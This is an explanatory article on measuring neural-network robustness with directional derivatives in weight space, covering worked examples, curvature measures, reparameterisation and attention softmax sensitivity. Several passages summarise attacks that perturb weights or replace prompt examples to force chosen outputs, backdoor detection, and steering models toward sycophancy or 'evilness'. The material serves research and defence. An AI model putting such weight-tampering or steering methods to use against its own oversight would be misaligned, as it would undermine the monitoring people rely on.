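# Directional derivatives in weight space as a test of the adversarial robustness of learned algorithms

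## What does it mean to test a learned algorithm with a directional derivative?

A directional derivative is the rate at which a quantity changes as you move from a given point in a chosen direction. On a hillside, it is the slope along one compass bearing. For a trained neural network, the point can be the full list of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The derivative is then the rate at which the network's output changes as the weights move slightly in one direction. A network is adversarially robust if it keeps working when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A directional-derivative test treats the measured slope as evidence about how easily an attacker could manipulate what the network has learned to do.

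The test has no standard form or benchmark. Researchers who study sensitivity, attacks and the inner workings of networks have built parts of it, usually for other purposes, and the parts do not all measure the same thing.

### Networks and the algorithms they learn

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input, such as the pixels of an image or the text of a prompt, and w is all the weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) works through this arithmetic with ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

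Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, uses "architecture" to mean a network's wiring and non-linear functions, without specific values for the weights. Training sets those values. A small network with three inputs, layers of four and five units and a single output has 47 weights, counting the biases, so each choice of values is a point in a 47-dimensional space called the network's weight space. A large language model's weight space has billions of dimensions.

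A learned algorithm is the procedure a trained network carries out, insofar as someone can describe it in simpler terms than the weights. A well-studied example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks trained on this task turn each number into an angle, add the angles, and convert the result back into a number. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this procedure the Clock. It reports that other networks, with different widths and attention strengths, tend to use a different procedure, the Pizza, and often run several imperfect copies of it in parallel.

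Some learned algorithms are themselves methods of learning. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) study small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Each prompt contains worked examples, which pair an input with its right answer, and then a new input to solve. Earlier work had shown that the simplest of these networks carries out one step of gradient descent, a standard fitting procedure, on the examples. It is less clear which algorithm larger transformers learn. Attacks designed against one larger transformer often failed on another with the same architecture and training recipe but a different random start, which suggests that the two had learned different algorithms. Each trained network therefore needs its own test, even if another network that solves the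 same task equally well has already been tested.

### The slope along one line

Write v for a direction in weight space: a list with one entry per weight, giving how much of the push goes to each. Keep the input x fixed. The directional derivative of f along v is the limit, as t shrinks to zero, of

[f(x; w + tv) − f(x; w)] / t.

The directional derivative is the change in the output after a small step of size t along v, divided by t, in the limit as t shrinks to zero. Where f is differentiable, this limit equals Jv, the product of v and the Jacobian, which is the table of first derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. In large networks, software can compute Jv in a single forward run without writing out the whole table, as Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues explain in *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022).

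A network with two weights shows the calculation in full. Let

f(x; w) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x),

and take x = 1 and w = (1, 2). The inner part gives ReLU(1) = 1, and multiplying by 2 gives an output of 2. Now raise the first weight to 1 + t. The output becomes 2 + 2t, so the derivative along the first weight's axis is 2. Raise the second weight to 2 + t instead and the output becomes 2 + t, a derivative of 1. The Jacobian is the row (2, 1), and the derivative along any direction (a, b) is 2a + b.

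Doubling v doubles the derivative, so comparing directions makes sense only when their vectors have the same length. Among directions of length one, the steepest is (2, 1)/√5, with a slope of √5, about 2.24. The slope along (1, −2)/√5 is zero because the gain from the first weight cancels the loss from the second. A tester could report any slope from about −2.24 to 2.24 for the same network at the same point, depending on the direction.

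*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that a directional derivative "examines one fixed line at a time." If a function is differentiable at a point, its slopes along the axes determine its slopes in every other direction, but differentiability can fail. In the two-weight network, when w1 is 0 and w2 is held at 2, the slope is 2 if w1 rises and 0 if it falls, so the limit that defines the derivative does not exist. The textbook also gives a subtler case, the function x1³/(x1² + x2²), with the value 0 at the origin, which has a slope there along every line. Its slopes along the two axes are 1 and 0, so a Jacobian would predict 1 for the direction (1, 1), but the actual value is 1/2, and the tester cannot work out this function's other slopes from the ones along the axes.

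### What an attacker may change

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what counts as success. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) classifies attackers by goal and capability. The goals range from lowering the network's confidence to making it assign a specific wrong label to a specific input. The capabilities range from complete knowledge of the network and its training data to having only a collection of inputs and outputs.

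The threat model also includes how much the attacker may change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that different distance measures encode very different ideas of a "small" change. In the two-weight network, suppose the attacker succeeds by pushing the output below 1. An attacker who may move the input x by up to 0.5 can lower the output only to exactly 1, and so fails. An attacker who may move each weight by up to 0.5 can set them to 0.5 and 1.5, which lowers the output to 0.75, and so succeeds.

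**The input or prompt.** An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong even though it is very close to one the network gets right. Papernot and colleagues made such inputs for a classifier of handwritten digits, using the Jacobian with respect to the input instead of the weights. They succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 4% of the input features on average. With language models, the attacker writes or edits part of the prompt. Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker who replaces one worked example can make the one-step gradient-descent network output any number the attacker chooses.

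Someone with access to the file that stores a network's weights can change them. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) studies how small such a change can be and still break a prediction. The change can also follow a meaningful direction in weight space. The Alignment Forum post *steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes finding one by briefly training one copy of a model towards some behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Moving a model's weights along this direction can change traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Attackers who corrupt the training data also change the weights, but Zhao treats that as a different threat model because it attacks the training procedure.

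Attention is the part of a transformer that mixes information between positions in the text, and the attention pattern is a table that records, as shares, how much each position draws on the others. An attacker normally can't change this table directly, because the network computes it from the prompt and the weights. But changing the prompt or the weights can shift the pattern, which can carry the wrong information into the answer. Theorists sometimes assume a more powerful attacker. *Deep lifts* (2026) considers one who adds a bounded disturbance to the computation at every layer, chosen based on the values there. Withstanding this attacker is a stronger requirement than withstanding changed inputs alone.

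### From a slope to a claim about attacks

Worst-case robustness means that no change allowed by the threat model makes the output fail. Structural immunity is worst-case robustness that follows from how the network computes and holds for all inputs in a stated set. Both are claims about every permitted change, so testing a few changes cannot establish them. Zhao warns that a failed attack may mean only that the search missed a better one.

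Random trials are even weaker evidence. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares random substitutions in a text with substitutions at the same positions chosen by HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients. Across six language models, with 5% or 30% of the text altered, HotFlip did more damage on average in every comparison. Direction also matters for repairs. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examines rewordings that had led a model to wrong answers. Shifting the model's internal values back towards those from the original prompt repaired 16 of 37 failures, while shifting them in random directions repaired none in 148 attempts.

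At a differentiable point, the full Jacobian identifies the steepest direction without trial and error, but the slope alone can make a network look safer or more vulnerable than it is. In the earlier two-weight network, the slope along the direction (1, −2) is zero. Yet moving the weights by s times that direction gives an output of (1 + s)(2 − 2s) = 2 − 2s², which has fallen to 0 by s = 1. A network that computes 1 + ReLU(w1 · x) also has an output of 2 at x = 1 and w1 = 1, and its slope along w1 is 1. But no value of x or w1 can push its output below 1, because ReLU never returns a negative number. If failure means an output below 1 and the attacker can't change the constant, this network is structurally immune despite its slope.

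A derivative measured at one point can sometimes tell a tester a good deal about an attacker's best move. The output of the two-weight network has to fall by 1 to reach the failure threshold, and the steepest slope is about 2.24 per unit step, so the tester would estimate that the attacker needs a weight change of length 1/2.24, or about 0.45. The true shortest distance is about 0.48. The estimate is close because the slope changes only a little over such a short distance. The main question about the test is whether anything similar holds in a network with billions of weights, for inputs that nobody has tried.

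The question is also hard to answer from published results, because papers measure different things. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* uses a Lipschitz constant for the weights, which bounds the change in output over a whole region. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) introduces its own normalised score for a model that is still in training. In one of its experiments, a weight change of size 0.00001 barely affected the loss on held-out text after 200 further training steps, but it changed 35.7% of the model's top predictions and 16.2% of its benchmark answers. This effect includes the extra training, so it is not a directional derivative of a finished network, but it suggests that a tester who differentiates only the loss could miss large changes in behaviour. *How Perturbations Propagate* finds that the robustness ranking of language model families depends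 on the metric.

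## How is sensitivity to a direction in weight space measured?

The slopes of the two-weight network took one line of algebra to calculate. For a trained network, a tester must choose which output to measure, which direction to change the weights in, what counts as a change of length one, and how to combine the results from many inputs into a single number. Researchers make these choices differently, which can change the result by orders of magnitude.

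### Choosing the output

A classifier or language model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. This difference is convenient to differentiate because it reaches zero exactly where the prediction flips. If the difference is 6 and its slope along a direction of length one is −3, a linear estimate is that the prediction flips after the weights move two units in that direction.

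Probabilities are harder to interpret than logit differences. With two possible answers and a logit difference of m, the right answer has probability p = 1/(1 + e^−m), and the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of m. At m = 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.000045, so a direction with a slope of −3 in the logit difference has a slope of only about −0.00014 in the probability. The usual training loss, −log p, flattens in the same way when a model is confident and right, so a tester who looks only at probabilities or loss can mistake a confident model for a robust one.

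With a language model, the tester often wants to measure a behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. The tester could sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour, but the count changes in jumps and depends partly on chance. A smoother measure uses a fixed set of answers, some that show the behaviour and some that don't, and differentiates the gap between their log-probabilities along the direction. The result describes only those answers, which may not be the ones the model would write.

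### Computing the derivative

Forward-mode differentiation carries a value and its rate of change along v through each step of the network. In the earlier two-weight network, with x = 1, w = (1, 2) and v = (a, b), the first weight has value 1 and rate a. Multiplying by x leaves both unchanged, and so does ReLU, because the value is positive. Multiplying by the second weight, which has value 2 and rate b, gives an output of 2, and the product rule gives its rate as 2a + b. That rate is the Jacobian-vector product Jv. The method needs no step size, and its only error is rounding.

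If the output is a single number and the tester wants to test many directions, backpropagation takes less compute. One backward run gives the whole gradient, and each direction then requires only the dot product of the gradient with v.

Some quantities have no usable derivative code, for instance when a separate program grades the model's answers. The tester can then run the network twice and take a central finite difference:

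[f(x; w + hv) − f(x; w − hv)] / 2h.

The central difference, which steps both ways along the direction, removes part of the error in a one-sided difference. Along the direction (1, 1), the two-weight network's output is (1 + t)(2 + t) = 2 + 3t + t², which has a slope of 3 at t = 0. With h = 0.1, a one-sided difference gives 3.1, while the central difference gives exactly 3. The central difference has an error of about h²/6 times the third derivative, so reducing h helps until rounding error dominates. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and as h shrinks the two outputs become so close that their difference is mostly rounding error, which dividing by 2h magnifies. For a function whose value and third derivative are both around one, the best h is roughly the cube root of the relative rounding error, or about 0.004 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.000005 in 64-bit arithmetic. It is sensible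 to try several values of h and look for a range where the estimate is stable.

Rounding can also erase the push itself. Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A random direction of length one in a billion-dimensional weight space has typical entries of about 0.00003, so even after a full step in that direction, most weights near 0.02 would round back to their old values. The tester would then see little change and could mistake this effect of the storage format for robustness. Converting the weights to 32-bit numbers before pushing them avoids this.

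Central differences and forward mode can disagree at a kink, such as w1 = 0 in the two-weight network. When w2 = 2, the central difference along w1 is 1, halfway between the slopes on the two sides. Forward mode gives 0 because most software defines the slope of ReLU at zero as 0.

### Combining many inputs

The slope along a direction v depends on the input. Suppose that pushing the weights along v raises the output at a rate of 3 on one input and lowers it at a rate of 3 on another. The average slope is 0, even though the output is sensitive to v on both inputs. The root mean square (the square root of the average squared slope) is 3, and so is the largest absolute slope. The maximum is appropriate when an attacker can choose the input, but it covers only the inputs in the sample.

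Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, measure how much the gradients for single examples cancel by dividing the squared length of their average by the average of their squared lengths. The ratio is 1 if all the gradients are the same and close to 0 if they mostly cancel. When it is close to 0, the slope can be almost zero over the full training set but steep over small batches, and Tan and colleagues prove that this gap widens as the batches get smaller. They argue that backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, tend to produce this pattern.

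### When the loss has no slope

The slope of the training loss can fail to show how sensitive a well-trained network is to a direction. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero by the usual definition, which *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also follows, so the slope is zero in every direction. For example, if the two-weight network has the loss L = ½(f − 2)² at x = 1, then at w = (1, 2) its output is exactly 2. The loss and all its slopes are zero there, but the output still has slopes of up to 2.24. Large language models rarely finish training exactly at a minimum, but the slope that remains may reflect where training happened to stop.

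One remedy is to differentiate the logits instead. Another is to use the next term in the expansion of the loss:

L(w + tv) ≈ L(w) + t v′g + ½t² v′Hv.

Here g is the gradient, v′ is v written as a row, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The number v′Hv is the curvature along v. In the example, H has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), so v′Hv equals (2a + b)², which is 5 along the steepest direction and 0 along (1, −2)/√5.

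The Fisher information matrix, F, gives a similar measure without requiring correct answers. The quantity v′Fv is the squared slope of log p along v, averaged over inputs and over answers sampled from the model's predictions. For small t, ½t² v′Fv approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far a set of probabilities has moved. The answers must come from the model because if the network fits the training answers almost perfectly, using those would again give slopes close to zero.

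Neither calculation requires the full matrix, which for a billion weights would have 10^18 entries. For a model that ends in softmax, one forward run gives the slope of every logit along v, and v′Fv for that input is the variance of those slopes, weighted by each answer's probability. If all the logits rise at the same rate, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change. But the variance is also tiny when one answer has nearly all the probability, so the Fisher form has the same problem with confident models.

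For the Hessian H, software differentiates the gradient along v to get the vector Hv, then takes its dot product with v to get v′Hv. Averaging v′Hv over random vectors whose entries are each 1 or −1 estimates the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, a common summary of overall curvature. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) uses this method on small image classifiers.

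These products are hard to compute for large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, point out that fast attention code such as Flash Attention usually lacks the second derivatives they require. Finding the direction of greatest curvature can also take hundreds of products, and most earlier studies stopped at around 10 million weights. Their substitute measure needs only forward passes. They move the weights in the direction of the next training update, find the smallest step size at which the loss rises above its starting value, and divide 2 by that step size. This usually takes five or six passes, and they applied it to models with up to 7 billion weights.

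The substitute answers a narrower question than v′Hv does. On a quadratic loss it equals the curvature along the update divided by the slope along it, so it has no meaning at an exact minimum, where the slope is zero. It also describes the direction that training would take next, which an attacker has no reason to follow. For any other direction, a tester can estimate the curvature from three forward runs:

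[L(w + hv) − 2L(w) + L(w − hv)] / h².

Rounding error matters more here than for a first derivative, because the formula divides by h².

### Where the directions come from

Random directions take the least computation to choose and require no assumptions about the model. Sensitivity to them is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, but it gives a baseline for judging other directions. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses random directions as a baseline for how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights. The experiments edited the weights along one direction to change the model's behaviour, then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further). The old behaviour often came back. Fine-tuning had moved the weights 2.9 times more along the edited direction than along 1,000 random directions of the same length, but it had barely reversed the edit.

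A gradient gives the steepest direction for the quantity the tester chose. A gradient from a single prompt is noisy because it depends on the wording as well as on the behaviour. *Steering by Influence* (2026) reduces the noise by pairing each prompt with one completion that contains a concept and one that doesn't. It computes a gradient from each contrast, scales every gradient to length one so that none dominates, and averages them.

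Directions can also come from the difference between two versions of a model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, layer by layer. They then apply singular value decomposition, which splits each matrix of differences into a sum of simple parts. Each part links one input pattern of the layer to one output pattern and has a numerical strength. The strongest parts tend to correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning. For each new prompt, Zhong and Raghunathan check how closely the model's internal values align with the output patterns of the strongest parts, and flag the prompt if the alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

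They tried this on 13 models with backdoors. It caught between 44% and 100% of the responses in which the trigger was present, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. They took no derivatives with respect to the weights, but multiplying an input pattern by its output pattern gives a matrix of weight changes, which is a direction that a tester could differentiate along. The method works best when the base model is available. With only the fine-tuned model's weights, it detected everything in some models and did little better than chance in others.

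In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger train two copies of a model to behave in opposite ways, then get a direction by subtracting one copy's weight changes from the other's. To produce the training data, they instruct a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, or its opposite, and collect its answers to simple questions. They then train each copy on one set of answers, without the instructions. Changes that both copies share, such as adapting to the format of the questions, should largely cancel.

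Fierro and Roger compared adding this direction to the weights with activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal values while it runs. On sycophancy questions unlike the training data, the weight direction worked better, especially at changing the content of the answers and not just their tone. When they steered models towards "evilness", activation steering generalized less well to multiple-choice questions about ethics, and the model's written reasoning more often disagreed with its final answer. According to the conference abstract, weight steering could also partly undo sycophancy that arose during task-specific fine-tuning, while keeping the gains on the task.

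They also used the direction for monitoring. Some models become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In most of their tests, the weight changes of such models pointed more towards the "evil" direction than those of control models, so the researchers could identify the affected models without seeing any bad answers. They describe this evidence as preliminary and tested for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions.

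Steering moves the weights a finite distance, so its success does not measure the derivative at the starting point. The proposed explanation for why steering works is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds almost linearly. If that is right, the derivative along the steering direction should predict the effect of a small step in that direction, and a tester could check this by comparing the predicted effect with the measured one.

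### Directional sharpness

Directional sharpness, which Tan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, is the measure with the most similar name. It tests how much a model's slopes change as the weights move. (Kalra and colleagues use the same term for curvature divided by slope along a training update.) Its procedure builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. SAM first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then updates the original weights using the gradient from the new position.

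To score a finished model, the tester draws a small batch of training examples and records ρ times the steepest slope of the loss on that batch. The tester then applies one SAM update and repeats the process with a new batch, usually for five or ten rounds. Each recorded value is squared and divided by the loss on the same batch, and the tester takes the logarithm of the result. The score is the standard deviation of these logarithms. A low score means that the slope stayed stable relative to the loss across the rounds.

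Tan and colleagues computed the score for 1,152 image classifiers and compared it with the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and on its training data. The rank correlation was 0.90, against 0.60 for an established measure of worst-case sharpness. They also compared sound models with faulty ones of equal accuracy. The score was about 16 times higher for a model trained with a backdoor than for its sound counterpart, while a conventional sharpness measure was 1.7 times higher. For a model trained on partly mislabelled data, the score was 5.6 times higher and the conventional measure 1.01 times higher. Computing the score took 0.21 seconds, less time than running the model on its test set.

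In these results, the score detects flawed training well, but resistance to attack is a different property. According to the theory behind the score, slopes that grow exponentially prove that the model is in an unstable region, but steady slopes do not prove that it is in a stable one. The paper also acknowledges that some backdoors may leave no trace in the training data or in the model's behaviour on it, in which case no score of this kind could detect them.

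"Certification" in the paper's title refers to a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets a company convince an outsider that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. Here the company would prove that its model's score on a fixed training set is below an agreed threshold. Extrapolating from an existing proof system, the paper estimates that this would take under 90 minutes for a mid-sized image classifier, compared with more than 13 years for a proof of the whole training run. The paper states that the proof verifies the score, not the link between the score and generalisation. Nor does the proof show that the model resists attacks, since a company could honestly prove a low score for a model that an attacker can easily break.

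### One function, many sets of weights

All of these numbers depend on which weights the network uses to represent its function. Multiplying the first weight of the two-weight network by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes the weights from (1, 2) to (10, 0.2). The function stays the same, because 0.2 · ReLU(10x) equals 2 · ReLU(x) for every x, but the slopes change.

| Quantity at x = 1 | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (10, 0.2) |
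|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of the output | (2, 1) | (0.2, 10) |
| Length of the gradient | 2.24 | 10.00 |
| Output after subtracting 0.01 times the gradient | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Shortest weight change that lowers the output to 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Length of the gradient after scaling each entry by its weight | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Multiplying by 1,000 instead of 10 would push the length of the gradient to about 1,000. This rescaling is a reparameterisation, a change of weights that leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used it to attack the popular idea that networks generalise well when training ends at a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away. They proved that rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum as large as one likes (provided the Hessian there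 isn't zero) without changing a single prediction. Another definition of flatness, the volume of the surrounding region with similar loss, was infinite at every minimum they considered, so it could not separate good networks from bad ones. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) stresses that the argument applies equally to gradients.

Scaling is only the simplest case. When two weight matrices act one after the other with nothing in between, so that the layer computes W2·W1·x, any invertible matrix A gives an equivalent pair:

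W2·A⁻¹ and A·W1.

The A⁻¹ and the A cancel. If there is a ReLU between the layers, most choices of A no longer work, but positive rescalings and reorderings of the units still do. Transformers allow many changes of the general form. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that each attention head, one of several parallel units that mix information between positions, allows them both in the matrices that compute its attention pattern and in those that carry information through it. If a head works with 64 numbers per position, each A is a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,096 entries to choose.

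Rescaling also explains the flat direction in the earlier example. The function stays the same as the weights move along the curve (α, 2/α), which at (1, 2) points along (1, −2), the direction with zero slope. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that, in general, a gradient has no component along such a curve. In a small attention model, the share of the gradient along one family of these directions was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. For random numbers of the same shape, the share was 0.35. A zero slope along one of these directions comes from the architecture, so it isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

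### Correcting for scale

Researchers have responded to Dinh and colleagues by including the size of the weights in their measures. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was an early example. One simple option is to use the weights themselves as the direction and compute w′Hw, which is 16 for both versions of the two-weight network under the squared loss. Another measure, adaptive sharpness, is based on multiplying each entry of the gradient by the size of its weight, as in the last row of the table. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, restate an existing limit on how much a ReLU network's output can change when its weights change. The limit measures the change in each layer as a fraction of that layer's size, so rescaling has no effect there either.

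None of these corrections covers every choice of A. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that this is why adaptive sharpness has predicted generalisation poorly in transformers. The paper proposes a measure that treats all equivalent settings of the attention weights as a single point and measures distance between these points along curved paths. It reports that this measure tracked generalisation in large vision and language transformers better than earlier measures did. Nobody has shown that it also tracks resistance to attack.

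Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, attribute the problem to how length is measured. If the direction is converted together with the weights, the directional derivative stays the same. For example, multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 turns the direction (a, b) into (10a, b/10), and its slope at the new weights is 0.2 · 10a + 10 · b/10 = 2a + b, as before. But the direction's length changes, so scaling it to length one gives a different result. They propose stating the rule for measuring length explicitly and converting it along with the weights and the direction. A tester who receives only the file containing (10, 0.2) cannot do this, because the conversion requires knowing both versions of the weights and how they are related.

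The rule could instead come from the network's own behaviour, most naturally through the Fisher matrix F. Ahmed and colleagues multiply the Hessian by the inverse of F and prove that the sum of the result's diagonal entries is the same for equivalent networks. The proof assumes that F has an inverse, but F has none if the function never changes along some direction v, such as (1, −2) in the example, because then v′Fv = 0. Kristiadi and colleagues note the same difficulty for networks with more weights than they need, which include most modern ones.

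In practice, researchers keep only the diagonal of F and add a small constant to it. Ahmed and colleagues do this in their experiments and say that the result is only approximately invariant. For example, the two-weight network computes the same function at (1, 2) and (10, 0.2), but with a constant of 0.1 and outputs treated as having random noise of variance one, it scores 1.88 at the first point and 1.28 at the second. These scores are still much closer than the largest raw curvatures, which are 5 and 100.

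Equivalent networks can respond differently to the same training step, which in the table lowers the output to 1.95 in one version and to 1.00 in the other. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that identical input-output behaviour does not determine how a model will respond to a weight update, so no amount of querying can reveal that response. Fine-tuning two equivalent models on the same examples can also move them in directions that have different effects.

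Whether to correct for scale therefore depends on the threat model. If an attacker can change a stored file of weights by a total distance of 0.2, the version with weights (10, 0.2) is vulnerable and the version with (1, 2) is safe, as the uncorrected slopes correctly indicate. If the attacker can instead change each weight by a fixed percentage, both versions fail when each weight shrinks by about 29%, so a scale-corrected measure is more appropriate. A claim about the learned algorithm itself must apply equally to both files, because both carry out the same procedure.

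## How is sensitivity to changes in attention measured?

The measurements so far treat a network's weights as one long list. In a transformer, a tester may care more about the attention pattern, which sets how much each position draws on the others. For instance, a transformer that learns from worked examples in its prompt can use those examples only through attention. A softmax produces this pattern, so the pattern's derivatives can mislead in the same way as those of a confident model's answer probabilities.

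### One attention head

A transformer turns each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. To compute its output for one token, the head compares that token's query q with the key k_j of every token j:

s_j = q · k_j / √d,

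where d is the number of entries in a query. The score s_j is high when q and k_j are long and point the same way. Softmax turns the scores into attention probabilities,

p_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_N)),

which are positive and sum to one over the N tokens. The output is p_1u_1 + … + p_Nu_N, where u_j is the value of token j. In language models, a mask usually leaves out the tokens that come later in the text.

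With two tokens, p_1 = 1/(1 + e^−g), where g = s_1 − s_2 is the gap between the scores. If the values are 3 and 1, equal scores give an output of 2, and a gap of 1 gives p_1 = 0.73 and an output of 2.46.

### Weights, scores and probabilities

A tester can push this computation at the weights, the scores or the probabilities, and the possible directions differ.

A token with vector x gives token j the score xMx_j′, where M = W_Q·W_K′/√d and vectors are written as rows. The query and key weights therefore affect the scores only through M. Equivalent versions of W_Q and W_K give the same M, so measuring a push to the weights by how far it moves M removes one of the ambiguities described in the previous section.

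A direction in the space of scores is any list of N rates of change, but only the differences between the rates matter, as with logits.

Attention probabilities always sum to one, so the entries of any direction in which they change must sum to zero. With two tokens, (1, −1) is a possible direction but (1, 0) is not. A tester who raises one probability without lowering another is measuring the response to a pattern that softmax cannot produce.

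Researchers studying a model's internals sometimes set attention scores or probabilities directly, or use a derivative to estimate the effect without running the intervention. For an attack on the weights or the prompt, the derivatives at the scores and probabilities are intermediate steps in a longer chain-rule calculation.

### The derivative of softmax

Write Z for the sum of all the e^(s_j), so that p_i = e^(s_i)/Z. Raising s_i increases both the numerator and Z, and the quotient rule gives a derivative of p_i(1 − p_i). Raising a different score s_j increases only Z, which gives −p_i·p_j. These entries form the softmax Jacobian,

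S = diag(p) − pp′,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and pp′ has p_i·p_j in row i and column j. If the scores change at rates r_1, …, r_N, then p_i changes at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the average of the rates weighted by the probabilities. A token gains attention only if its score rises faster than this average.

The norm of S is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The absolute values in row i of S add up to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2, with the maximum at p_i = 1/2. The norm of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed the largest sum of absolute values in any row, so the norm of S is at most 1/2. It equals 1/2 when there are only two tokens and their scores are equal.

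Many earlier papers used 1 as the limit on the ratio of the change in attention probabilities to the change in attention scores. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the limit can be lowered to 1/2 but no further, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) obtains the same value. When Nair made small random changes to the attention scores of two language models, the largest ratios were close to this limit, at 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B.

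The norm falls towards zero as attention concentrates on one token. If that token has probability 1 − ε, with ε below a half, no row sum exceeds 2ε(1 − ε), so the norm is below 0.002 when the probability is 0.999. The norm is also small when attention is uniform, where it equals 1/N. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove a tighter upper bound that covers both extremes. The bound is p₁(1 − (p₁ − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second largest probabilities.

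Duvvuri and Dhillon (2024), in *LASER*, found that about 80% of the attention probabilities in a 2.2-billion-parameter language model were below 0.001 during training. That figure alone doesn't show that the model's attention is insensitive. If two tokens each get almost half the attention and 998 others share the rest, 99.8% of the probabilities are tiny, but the norm is close to 1/2.

### From the weights to the output

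Suppose a tester pushes M along a direction B, which is a matrix of the same shape. For a token with vector x, the score of token j changes at the rate r_j = xBx_j′. The probability p_j then changes at the rate p_j(r_j − r̄), and the output changes at the rate

p_1(r_1 − r̄)u_1 + … + p_N(r_N − r̄)u_N.

This sum is the attention-weighted covariance between the score changes and the values. It is zero if all the scores change by the same amount, if all the values are equal, or if one token has all the attention. Even a large change in attention doesn't affect the output when the values are equal, but it can affect the output greatly when one token has all the attention, even though the derivative is zero in both cases.

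For example, if the two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores for the first token are the top row of M. If that row is (1, 0) and the rest of M is zero, the gap is 1. Moving M along the direction of length one whose top row is (1, −1)/√2 raises the gap at a rate of √2, or 1.41. Multiplying by p_1(1 − p_1), which is 0.197, gives a rate of 0.278 for p_1. The values differ by 2, so the output for the first token rises at a rate of 0.556.

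### Saturated attention

If we change the top row of M to (10, 0), the gap becomes 10. The first token then gets 99.995% of the attention, and the derivative of p_1 with respect to the gap is about 0.000045.

| Score gap | Probability of first token | Derivative with respect to the gap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 2.76 |
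| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 1.24 |

If the gap falls by 12, from 10 to −2, the derivative at the starting point predicts that p_1 will drop by about 0.0005. It actually drops by 0.88, and the output falls from 3.00 to 1.24. The slope is more than 5,000 times steeper when p_1 is halfway through its fall than at the starting point, where the tester measured it. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a small derivative hides a successful attack.

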